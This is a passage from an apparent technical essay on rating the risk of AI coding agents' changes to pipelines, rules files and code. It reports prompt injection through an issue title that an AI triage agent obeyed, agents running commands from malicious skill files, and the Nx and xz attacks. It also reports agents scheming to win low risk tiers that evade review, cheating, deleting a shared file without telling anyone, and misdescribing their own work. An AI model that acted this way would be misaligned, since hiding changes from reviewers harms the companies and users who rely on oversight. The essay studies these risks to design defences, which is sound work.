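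The same pipeline may run the tools that assign tiers. For example, if an edit removes the step that compares old and new capabilities, a later change that gives the software network access could be rated low-risk.

### Files behind the pipeline file

GitHub Actions reads its pipeline files from a single folder, so a path rule can catch edits to them more reliably than it could catch the date helper. But the shop's pipeline also runs `deploy.sh`, which is outside that folder. Anyone who can edit that script can change what the shop deploys without touching the pipeline file.

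In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often ordinary development changes the files that an approved file relies on without changing the approved file itself. For one approved file in each of 20 public codebases, usually a pipeline file, Hossen listed everything a run is set up to read, a median of five files. Of the 542 commits that changed at least one listed file, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. The share may be lower elsewhere, because Hossen chose codebases whose approved files rely on others. In one demonstration, a one-line edit to a policy setting lowered the number of people who had to approve high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check on the approved file still passed.

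Hossen proposes tying each approval to the whole list, so that a change to any file on it requires a new approval. About one commit in ten in these codebases would have required one, which seems acceptable for a deployment that holds production keys. Compiling the list is harder. Two coding agents included every necessary file in 59 of 62 attempts, but in two of the other three they listed no Terraform files for a Terraform deployment. The list should therefore come from something a program can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of the files it reads. Every file on the list should get at least the tier of the job that uses it.

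### Merge rates and successful builds

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied pull requests from five agents, including 8,031 that changed files in YAML, the format of most pipeline files. Pipeline files made up 7,817 of 711,923 file changes, or about 1.1%. The abstract gives the share as 3.25%, but that figure covers all YAML files.

Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed a pipeline and 71.80% of those that didn't. The gap probably reflects the mix of agents. OpenAI Codex had the highest merge rates and changed YAML files least often, so it raised the average for pull requests that didn't change a pipeline. Three of the five agents had higher merge rates when they changed a pipeline, so the gap doesn't show that maintainers trust pipeline changes less.

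Builds succeeded about equally often, in 75.59% of runs with pipeline changes and 74.87% without. Ghaleb concludes that agents' pipeline changes are as reliable as their other code and suggests that most may not need extra scrutiny. The conclusion is reasonable if "reliable" means that the pipeline runs, but it doesn't justify skipping extra scrutiny, because a successful build doesn't show that a pipeline is secure. A pipeline that exposes a key to strangers can finish without an error, and deleting a failing test makes a build more likely to succeed.

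When a pull request changes both the code and the pipeline that tests it, passing the tests is not independent evidence that the code works. Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification.

They also measured whether such combined changes take longer to merge. Since combined changes tend to be larger, they matched each one with a change to application code alone. Both changes came from the same agent, used the same family of programming languages, affected the same kind of location in the codebase, and touched a similar number of application files. Either both included tests or neither did.

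In the larger dataset, which had 687 pairs, the combined changes took a median of 16.6 hours to merge and their partners 3.5 hours. Adjusted for the number of lines changed, the project's popularity and other factors, the estimated merge time was 3.24 times as long for combined changes and 3.8 times as long for those that edited a pipeline. The typical difference within a pair was much smaller. In half of the pairs, the combined change merged sooner or took at most about 50 minutes longer. The other dataset had only 80 pairs and showed no significant difference.

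Soualhi and Suleiman describe the result as causal, but matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. They didn't know, for instance, whether a change fixed a bug or added a feature. They also left out changes that projects never merged and, in the larger dataset, the 30% of combined changes that had no suitable match. The 3.24 figure is good evidence that size alone doesn't explain the delay, but weaker evidence that the infrastructure files caused it. A delay also doesn't show that anyone was careful, since a broken build takes time to fix too.

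Soualhi and Suleiman found that, among contributors without permission to edit a project directly, 82.7% of human pull requests received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. These figures cover changes of every kind, but they suggest that a company can't rely on habit to get an agent's pipeline edit reviewed. The researchers recommend that projects turn off automatic merging for pipeline and infrastructure folders and require approval from someone other than the author.

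### The Nx attack

GitHub says that many recent attacks on open-source software begin in a pipeline. One of the best-documented attacks began with a file that an AI agent probably wrote.

Nx, a tool for building software, has about 6 million installs a week. In a pull request on 21 August 2025, a contributor added a pipeline file that checked the titles of other pull requests. *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (Houwing, 2025) points out that the change carried the label "Generated with Claude Code". Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) also identifies Claude Code as the likely author.

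A mistake in the file allowed strangers to run their own commands inside the pipeline. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's account of the attack, the attackers used this access to reach a second pipeline, which held the key for publishing Nx on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August they published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for about four hours.

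Attackers publicly leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. They then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private codebases public. Their software also prompted AI tools on victims' machines to look for sensitive files. This worked in fewer than a quarter of cases, partly because many victims had no such tool and partly because some tools refused.

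The title check enforced a style of wording, so a reviewer could easily have put it in a low tier. Its authority came partly from a trigger that gave it access to secrets and partly from a setting outside the file. The Nx codebase still had GitHub's original default, which let pipelines write to the codebase as well as read it. GitHub made read-only the default in February 2023, but only for new codebases. A team therefore can't rate a pipeline file from its text alone unless the file declares its own permissions. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that GitHub changed many more defaults between March and July 2026.

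Nx already required a code owner to approve every pull request, but Houwing concludes that nobody involved recognised the danger. GitHub's code scanner would have detected the mistake and is free for public projects, but it is off by default. Unlike a missing access check, this flaw looks much the same in every codebase, so pipeline edits should require at least a scan and a reviewer.

GitHub Security Lab reported that correcting the file on the main branch didn't completely remove the flaw, because old copies on other branches could still run. Nx made a more lasting repair by limiting what a stolen credential could do. It stopped using a stored publishing key and now requires a person to confirm each release with a second login factor. A future mistake in a title check would therefore give an attacker much less authority.

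Attackers who have stolen a developer's account don't need to find a flaw. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two GitHub accounts added a file named `security-audit.yml` to hundreds of codebases in October 2026. Despite its name, the file sent the codebases' credentials to an outside server. *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious pipeline file ran in at least 1,806 codebases. A tier for pull requests can't stop someone who can edit the main copy directly, so the codebase has to block direct edits, even from trusted accounts.

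### Agents that run inside pipelines

Some pipelines now start an agent automatically, for example to review a pull request or sort bug reports. The agent may read text written by strangers while running on a machine that holds credentials.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a security blog's account of an attack on Cline, which makes a coding agent. The attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report, an AI agent that sorted the reports obeyed it, and the attacker obtained Cline's publishing key. On 17 February 2026, about 4,000 downloads of a tampered version installed a second agent, OpenClaw, without the users' consent. Cline observed no malicious behaviour, according to The Hacker News (2026), and has revoked the key and changed how it publishes. The consequences were mild only because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw rather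 than something more harmful.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched about 197,000 active codebases on GitHub and found that 6,345 had used coding agents in their pipelines. Among the current pipelines that start when someone opens or comments on an issue, 85% restrict who can start them, but only 19% declare what their access token may do. The other 81% don't necessarily have too much access, because the codebase's default may be read-only. But a reviewer can't tell the default from the file, and an old default can go unnoticed, as it did at Nx.

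### Instructions that later agents obey

Many codebases also contain files written for agents. A rules file lists conventions, such as which tests to run. A skill file explains how to do a particular job and may come with scripts. A settings file determines which commands an agent may run without asking. Rules and skill files are closer to code than to documentation because later agents act on them.

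Suppose an agent working on the shop adds this line to the rules file: "Support staff can see all orders, so support pages don't need ownership checks." The line is true when the agent writes it. A year later, another agent builds a support page that customers can also open. It follows the rule and leaves out the check, so any customer can read other people's orders.

A rules file should therefore get the tier of the most powerful code that agents write under it. That tier will often be high, but its requirements are manageable if the file is short and changes rarely. A company can lower the general rules file's tier by giving the payments folder its own file, so that the general one covers only less powerful code.

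Some instruction files are long and change often. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,248 files that GitHub's tools turn into pipelines. Each file has a header that sets triggers and permissions, followed by instructions to an agent in ordinary language. The median length of the instructions was about 560 words, and each file had changed 17 times on average. In a hand-labelled sample, only 9.4% addressed the kind of hidden instruction that misled Cline's agent. The rest may still have other defences, such as narrow permissions in the header, which are stronger than a request to ignore hostile text.

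In the codebase for Microsoft's .NET runtime, agents propose edits to their own instructions. After maintainers rejected an agent's attempt to change a cryptography test, another agent proposed a rule to refer such cases to the engineers responsible for that area. A person reviewed the rule before it took effect. The rule narrowed what agents could do, but a similar edit could broaden it, so people should keep reviewing these edits.

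Teams also copy skill files from public collections. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 2,826 skill files that each contained a harmful command. Across 5,629 runs, Gemini CLI tried to execute the command about 96% of the time and Qwen Code between 72% and 74%. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 2% of runs.

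The Qwen Code figure is less certain, because the three AI models that judged the runs agreed on that agent's results no more often than chance. Other agents may also be more cautious, since the researchers chose these two because they were available at Transurban, the toll-road company that took part in the study. Malicious skills also seem to be rare. Yang and colleagues cite a check of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. But if an agent follows most malicious skills, a team can't rely on it to reject one. Someone should review a skill file before any agent loads it, and rate its scripts by what the agent running them can access.

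Settings need even more protection, because an edit to them can loosen the agent's own limits. In the two agents Hossen studied, a standing permission to run a command depends only on the command's text. If a user lets an agent run `./test.sh` without asking, the permission still applies after the agent rewrites the script. A company should keep settings where the agent can't change them and withdraw standing permissions when the scripts behind them change.

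### Pipeline edits that can rank low

Pipeline edits are best treated as high-risk unless a program can verify that they change only harmless parts of the file. Putting every edit in the top tier would be simple, but reviewers would then spend time on spelling corrections.

| Edit | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label "Run payment tests" to "Payment tests" | Low | It changes only the text in the log |
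| Add a test to a job with no secrets and read-only access | Low or medium | The test runs new code, but that code can reach little |
| Use a new version of a step from another codebase | High if the job holds credentials | Somebody else's code runs with those credentials |
| Change triggers, permissions or secrets | High | It can give strangers or other code more access |
| Remove a check, or let the pipeline continue when one fails | High | Every later change loses that protection |
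| Change what gets deployed, where, or who must approve it | High | It controls the live site directly |

Even renaming the `test` job could block every merge, because GitHub's merge rules identify a required check by its name. Somebody might then remove the requirement so that merges can resume. Renaming a single step within the job doesn't have this effect.

A program can compare the old and new files field by field, as it can with a Terraform plan. It should propose the low tier only if every difference is on a short list of safe edits, and the high tier otherwise. Steps from other codebases need exact version identifiers, because whoever controls a movable label like the `v5` in `actions/checkout@v5` can change the code behind it without editing the shop's file. Houwing also suggests keeping shared pipeline files in a separate codebase. The comparison program and its list of safe edits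 belong there too, so that the agent whose changes they rate can't edit them.

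## When the author of the code wants a lower tier

Storing the list of safe edits where the agent can't change it protects the rating tool, but the agent still supplies much of what the tool reads. It names the files, writes the description and decides what goes into each pull request. If an agent preferred a low tier, its mistakes would all lower the rating, whereas a careless agent's mistakes would sometimes raise it too.

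### Why an agent might prefer a low tier

An AI agent's usual reason for seeking a lower tier is to finish its task sooner. If a high tier means waiting two days for a reviewer and a low tier means an immediate merge, the agent can save time by making a change look routine. This can lower the rating without reducing the authority the software will hold, much as some models cleared scanner warnings without removing the danger. Human programmers face the same temptation. Judging agents on how quickly their changes merge strengthens the temptation, so companies should leave waiting time out of any score they use to train or choose agents.

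An agent might also have an aim that its developers never intended, and prefer less scrutiny while pursuing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for this behaviour, defines scheming as "covertly pursuing misaligned goals". A scheming agent behaves well where it expects people to check and pursues its hidden goal where it doesn't. It could use a company's list of low-tier changes to find where nobody looks closely. *SchemeArena* (2026) describes stress tests of five older agents, in which adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming. The tests were designed to provoke scheming, so they don't show how often it happens in everyday programming.

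The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies models that act on what they believe their grader rewards. A grader here is any process that scores or monitors a model, which would include a tool that assigns tiers. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

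A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the model became more sensitive to the grader during training. These versions had no safety training and o3 is an old model, so the percentages don't describe current products. But the late version would have looked honest to anyone who tested it only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

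Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another aim. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* suggests that one problem can lead to the other, because a model that learned to cheat on flawed training tasks also misbehaved in other ways. A team assigning tiers doesn't need to know which motive an agent has, since the same precautions work against both.

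### Which inputs the author controls

The precautions depend on separating what the author of a change can set from what it can't.

| Input to the rating | Can the author set it? | Safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | Yes | May raise the tier |
| Names and folders of new files | Yes | May raise the tier |
| Division of the work into changes | Yes | Rate related changes together |
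| Permissions and secrets of the running service | Not through this change | May raise or lower the tier |
| Programs that include the code | Not through this change | May raise or lower the tier |

Suppose a rule gives a change a low tier whenever its description mentions only wording. An author who wants a low tier can write such a description for any change, so the tier now shows only what the author wrote. If the description can raise the tier but never lower it, a false one achieves nothing:

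tier = the higher of (the tier from facts the author can't set, the tier from what the author says)

The result can't fall below the first of these two tiers, whatever the author writes. An honest author can still help by pointing out a risk the tools missed. For the date helper, "show the time as well as the date" is a true and harmless description, and `utils/` is a sensible folder, but the edit still gets a high tier because the payment service includes the helper.

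A rating is only as reliable as the facts that the code's author cannot set. The author may still state a fact that lowers the tier, as long as someone else can check it. If an agent reports that it edited only comments, a program can build the software from both versions and compare the results. An exact match justifies a low tier even if nobody trusts the agent.

An agent that can edit infrastructure files can change a service's permissions, so the team should rate the code against the permissions that will apply after both the code and infrastructure changes. The author also partly controls the code itself. If a tool misses one in ten calls at random, it will miss about one in ten dangerous calls. An author who knew the tool's gaps could make that share much higher, so accuracy measured on code from honest authors overstates how well the tool works against a dishonest one.

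Descriptions are unreliable even without bad intent. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They flagged 1.7% as clear mismatches, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, but their method missed 45% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. They also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, which is unlikely to lower a tier. Another 22.0% understated the scope, which could lower one. The study didn't examine intent, and carelessness could explain every case.

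### The xz Utils backdoor

A human author has already shown that a file can look unimportant and still hold a lot of authority. In March 2024, Freund's *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* revealed that somebody had hidden malicious code in xz Utils, a set of compression tools. Most of it was in files stored with the project's test data. The code affected OpenSSH, which servers use for remote logins. OpenSSH doesn't use xz directly, but several versions of Linux had modified it to work with another component that depended on the xz library.

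A path rule would probably have put the test data in a low tier, and someone reading OpenSSH's original source code would have found no link to xz, because the link existed only in the assembled operating system. A high tier would have justified a much closer look than people usually give a compression library, though it wouldn't have exposed the backdoor by itself. Freund found the problem only because logins had slowed from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. One case can't show how common such attacks are, and it isn't evidence about what AI agents will do.

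Reading all the source code has a limit too. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a compiler that gives its author a hidden way into a login program, although the source code of both programs shows no trace of it. This is possible because people run what the compiler produces, not the source code itself. Thompson concluded that checking source code can never be enough to make untrusted code safe.

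Engineers have since developed countermeasures, such as compiling the same source with a second, independent compiler. The argument still applies to any program that handles other programs, so tools that build software or assign tiers belong in the top tier. An agent also shouldn't write the tool that rates its own work.

### Tests of scope and cheating

Public tests of agent behavior give very different impressions. The most reassuring is *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, June 2026), in which two Claude models worked on ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines. A script compared the files they changed with a list of the files each task should involve. In 64 runs, no agent edited a file outside the list.

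Even if those runs were independent and typical of a company's work, the true rate could be as high as about 4.6% (at 95% confidence). The runs repeated ten small tasks, so they were neither independent nor typical, and the uncertainty is greater. The agents also had little reason to go outside their scope, because they passed the hidden checks in every run without doing so. Schmalbach acknowledges that control over an agent's authority "remains untested".

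The results are less comforting in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The estimates are imprecise (Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, and a company choosing an agent should take it into account.

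The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating by all five models in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. An agent's own account of whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor reason to lower a tier.

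None of these tests measures deliberate evasion of ratings. Neither Schmalbach's study nor the tracker offered agents a lower tier. An agent that edits only the permitted files can still describe its work misleadingly, and one that cheats to finish a task may have no hidden aim. A scheming agent would try to behave well in any test it recognised. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests.

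Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* describes training that cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in unfamiliar tests. But the models often became more aware of being tested as well, and a model that knows it is being tested can hide its scheming without changing its aims. The drop may therefore overstate how much the training reduced scheming.

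A more direct experiment would give agents the same change to make under two conditions, one where a high tier delays the task and one where it has no consequences. Researchers could then compare how the agents described and divided the work. A company can get weaker evidence from its own records by comparing the tier an agent proposes with an independent rating of the same change. Honest errors should be too high roughly as often as too low, so an agent that keeps proposing tiers that are too low should lose the right to propose tiers.

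### Defences and their costs

The xz case is a strong argument for rating the assembled system. The team builds the software with all its libraries, works out what it can do with its production permissions, and applies the resulting tier to every change that goes into it. File names and descriptions then have little influence on the rating. But the rating has to wait for the build, and it is less precise. Harmless code in a powerful service also gets a high tier, so reviewers have more to read.

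A second precaution is to have someone other than the author rate the code. The author shouldn't choose the tier, configure the rating tool or pick the reviewer. A separate rater can set a provisional tier from the code and the deployment records, then read the author's description and use it only to raise the tier. This requires a second analysis by someone who knows less about the change than its author.

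Separating the author from the rater offers less protection when the two are similar models. In Schmalbach's study, the reviewers came from the same model family as the agents and may have shared their preferences. Two of the three reviewers still caught an agent's claim to have fixed four failing login tests when only two had been failing. A rater from another developer, or a conventional analysis tool, is less likely to share the author's blind spots.

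Catching an agent may not be enough if other agents can see what it tried. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. They were trying to pass automated checks rather than lower a tier, but a company can guard against both with little effort by keeping rejected attempts out of the records that other agents read.

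Rating changes one at a time also lets an author get a lower tier by dividing the work. Two changes made a month apart could add powers that are dangerous only in combination, such as reading private records and emailing outsiders, and each change could reasonably get a medium tier. This can easily happen by accident when several people or agents work on the same tool.

The team can find such combinations by comparing the current system with the last version reviewed as a whole. For the shop that merges 200 changes a week, a weekly comparison adds only one analysis. But if the tier has risen, engineers have to work out which of the 200 changes were responsible, and the combination may have been live for days. Comparing before every deployment would prevent that delay but require more analyses. A company could reserve the more frequent check for services that hold payment keys or control logins.

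### Harm within a correct rating

A capable schemer might accept a high rating for a refund function, rather than try to lower it, and hide a deliberate flaw in the code. If the reviewer missed the flaw, customers would lose money even though the rating was correct.

This objection is correct, so high-tier work is harder to delegate than the earlier estimates for the online shop suggest. In those estimates, a flaw in the refund code had a 50% chance of causing harm, and a flaw in the access-role file had a 25% chance. If the author plants a flaw in order to use it, both chances are close to 100%. To stay within the $100 limit, the company could then tolerate a flaw in only one in 4,000 refund changes instead of one in 2,000, and in one in 80,000 access-role changes instead of one in 20,000. Flaw rates from coding benchmarks can't show that an agent meets these limits, because the benchmarks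 count mistakes, and a scheming agent could avoid mistakes whenever it expected a test.

The objection is much weaker for low-tier work. In the same example, a ruined page style costs the shop $200 whether the agent ruined it by accident or on purpose. A hundred acts of sabotage would cost $20,000, so the shop still needs to watch for repeated failures, but no single one could empty its accounts. That limit holds whatever the agent's motives, which nobody can yet measure reliably, as long as the rating is correct and the agent can't change the facts behind it.

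## Authority compared with other predictors of harm

Even a correct authority rating limits the harm from low-tier changes only if authority predicts harm well. A team could instead rank changes by their size, who or what wrote them, the agent's working environment, or a trained model's prediction of failure. All four are easier to measure than authority, so rating authority is worth the effort only if it predicts serious harm that they don't.

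### Size, author and sandbox

Size is a poor predictor on its own. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* compared 149 changes that had caused incidents at Prime Video with 2,831 that hadn't. It scored models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching risky changes without raising false alarms. A model based only on size, such as the number of lines added, scored 0.565, compared with 0.809 for one based only on the code's structure, such as its complexity.

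A change's size is more useful for predicting how many minor faults it contains. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that the number of code-quality issues differed among five agents mainly because some wrote longer changes.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents or humans write riskier code. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found edits that could break other code in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of human ones. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), projects reverted commits by Claude Code 32% less often than human commits, but reverted commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study in which agents' code needed corrections about 1.5 times as often as human code.

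AI authorship is also becoming too common to single out dangerous changes. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 AI was generating nearly 70% of the new code of known origin at one large company.

The agent's working environment is also a poor predictor of harm, because it can be the same for every change. Meta's maintenance agent, RACER, writes its changes in a sandbox, and the company was merging about 3,000 of them a week when Adams and colleagues studied it. Since all of these changes are written in a sandbox, Meta uses other criteria to decide which can skip human review. Working offline doesn't ensure secure code either. The agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark worked offline and still wrote some insecure code.

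### Meta's Diff Risk Score

The strongest alternative to authority as a predictor of harm is a prediction learned from past failures. Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause a severe incident, such as an outage or a serious privacy, security or billing problem. Meta developed it to relax code freezes, which stopped engineers from merging anything during busy periods.

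In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained several versions of a model on 855,282 code changes from one part of Meta, including 1,981 that had caused severe incidents. The labels identifying these 1,981 changes are unusually reliable because Meta investigates each severe incident and identifies its cause.

The simplest version, a regression, combines about a dozen facts on each change, including the number of files, the author's experience, previous incidents in the same files, and whether the code belongs to a highly critical service. The best version is a language model that reads the change's title, the author's test plan and the edited code. The researchers trained it to answer 1 for a change that caused an incident and 0 for one that didn't. The score is the probability the model assigns to 1.

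Meta uses the scores to rank changes, then holds back the riskiest share. The researchers tested this on 181,052 later changes, which had caused 305 severe incidents.

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch only about the same share of incidents. About 1 in 110 of the 5% of changes that the language model rated riskiest caused a severe incident, compared with about 1 in 2,600 of the half it rated safest. The model did almost as well in another part of the company, so its success doesn't depend on one group's code.

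Meta reports that the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes during a 2024 event when a freeze would have blocked them. Meta now also uses the score to help decide which AI-written changes skip human review. Changes from RACER tasks with a good safety record can qualify if they score in the safest half. Changes from other AI sources normally have to be in the safest 20%.

The score leaves out how much damage an incident would do, so a short outage and a leak of every customer's records both count as one severe incident. In the expected-loss formula, the score roughly covers the chance of a flaw and the chance that something triggers it, while authority covers the loss.

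The score also learns only from incidents that somebody noticed, and an agent could try to lower its change's score through the title and test plan, which it writes itself.

Meta requires human review for any change that touches code covered by US financial reporting law, whatever its score. It has also permanently barred some RACER tasks that caused incidents or target sensitive areas. These exclusions resemble a simple authority rule, used alongside the prediction.

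### Measured flaw rates in the formula

Flaw rates seem to vary less than losses do. In the results from Wu and colleagues, the share of attempts that produced working but vulnerable code ranged from 43% for memory safety to 88% for information exposure, about a twofold difference. If flaw rates varied as much as losses, authority would be a weak basis for ranking changes.

In the online shop example, a mistake in the page style costs $200 and one in the access-role file costs $8 million, which is 40,000 times as much. Suppose those losses also apply to a help page and a login service. Even if the help page gets the highest measured flaw rate and the login service the lowest, and something triggers every flaw, the order is clear:

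| Change | Chance of a flaw | Loss (invented) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help page | 88% | $200 | $176 |
| Login service | 43% | $8 million | $3.44 million |

The benchmark's flaw rates are too high to represent ordinary work, but the ranking depends only on the ratio between them. In Meta's results for everyday changes, the riskiest 5% caused severe incidents about 23 times as often as the safest half. That ratio is much larger than the benchmark's but far smaller than 40,000.

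But a 23-fold difference can reverse the order of neighbouring tiers. The shop's refund code has 20 times the potential loss of its report query, so an unusually risky query could have a higher expected loss than an unusually safe refund change. Authority therefore reliably separates the top of the ranking from the bottom, and a learned score can improve the order in between.

### Where the arithmetic breaks

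Code that could cause a large loss may still have a low expected loss if it rarely runs. Suppose the shop has a recovery script that could destroy $8 million of data but runs only once a century. With a 2% chance of a flaw, the expected loss in any year is $1,600, less than the refund code's $4,000, so a team might reasonably check the refund code first. If an attacker can start the script at will, its expected loss rises to $160,000, and the team would have reason to check the script first.

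Some losses are too uncertain to calculate. A leak of medical records might cost a company $1 million or $1 billion, depending on who gets them and what courts decide. Either figure puts the code in the top tier, but the amount of evidence required that the code is sound depends on which figure is right. If a flaw has a 25% chance of being triggered and the company limits expected loss to $100 per change, it could tolerate a flaw in one change in 2,500 for a $1 million loss, or one in 2.5 million for a $1 billion loss.

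Flaws can also be harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, if one page of a website reveals other customers' invoice numbers, the invoices are still safe as long as the invoice page shows each one only to its owner. They are also safe if the invoice page lacks that check but the numbers are secret and impossible to guess. If the numbers are revealed and the check is missing, anyone can read every invoice.

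If the two flaws are independent and each has a 2% chance of occurring, both will occur 0.04% of the time. If both together would cause an $8 million loss, the expected loss is $3,200. If one agent writes both pages under the same mistaken assumption, the chance of both flaws could be close to 2% and the expected loss close to $160,000. Calculating the expected loss for each change separately would give neither figure.

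### How projects treat agents' security changes

A formal rating would add little if reviewers already gave powerful changes the closest attention. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Among 33,596 pull requests, it identified 1,293 meant to improve security, for example by fixing a known flaw or adding a login feature.

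Projects merged 61.5% of the security changes they had reached a decision on and 77.3% of the others. The median decision took 3.92 hours for security changes and 0.11 hours for the rest, and reviewers left more than twice as many comments on the security changes.

Much of the gap in merge rates between security changes and ordinary ones has little to do with security. When Siddiq and colleagues compared changes with descriptions of similar length, the gap disappeared for short and medium descriptions and fell to 6.8 percentage points for long ones. The overall gap of 15.8 points is also larger than the gap for any single agent, because OpenAI Codex, which had the highest merge rates, wrote most of the ordinary changes but far fewer of the security ones.

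Reviewers' attention also didn't follow authority closely. New security features took a median of 9.95 hours. Changes to configuration and compliance files, which include access rules, took only 0.86 hours and had the highest merge rate of the four types, at 70%. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) similarly found that projects merged 79% of agents' pipeline changes but 64% of their bug fixes. An access rule or pipeline edit can grant as much power as a new login feature, but a company shouldn't assume reviewers will slow down for it.

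None of these figures measures harm, and a rejection doesn't show that a change was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

### Vulnerabilities and outages in production

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces published vulnerabilities to the code that introduced them. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code and classed 43 as high or critical severity. InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

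The rise could come from more AI-written code, better tracing or bad luck in a few projects. Five of the ten latest entries were in one program, OpenClaw. The count is also incomplete, because only 24% of the 46,831 security notices the lab scanned came with a fix. Nobody knows how much AI-written code was safe, so the project can't calculate a failure rate.

Amazon's outages in March 2026 attracted more attention, but their cause is disputed. Four severe incidents hit its retail website in a week, and one locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes" and other factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

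Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It said an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The outages are therefore weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

The reported responses are more useful because they reflect different ideas of risk. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reported that experienced staff would have to approve AI-assisted changes, although Amazon denied adding new approval requirements. A senior executive's note promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop.

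If Amazon's explanation is right, a rule for AI-written code wouldn't have applied to the incident, and a rule for AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had mentioned the AI's advice. A rule based on what the software controls applies no matter who wrote the code or where the idea came from.

### Surveys of engineering leaders

Surveys suggest that problems are widespread, but they record what managers believe. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, 81% of whom said their organisation had suffered a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. The debugging company Undo ran the survey, and it benefits from concern about bugs. A leader at a large company could also have answered yes after one incident in 100,000 changes.

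*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a survey by CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, about the checks that might catch such failures. In the survey, 93% of organisations had a formal review and release process for AI-generated code, but only 56% said they always enforced it. If those answers are accurate, many companies that adopted tiers would sometimes ignore them.

### Routine changes that cause outages

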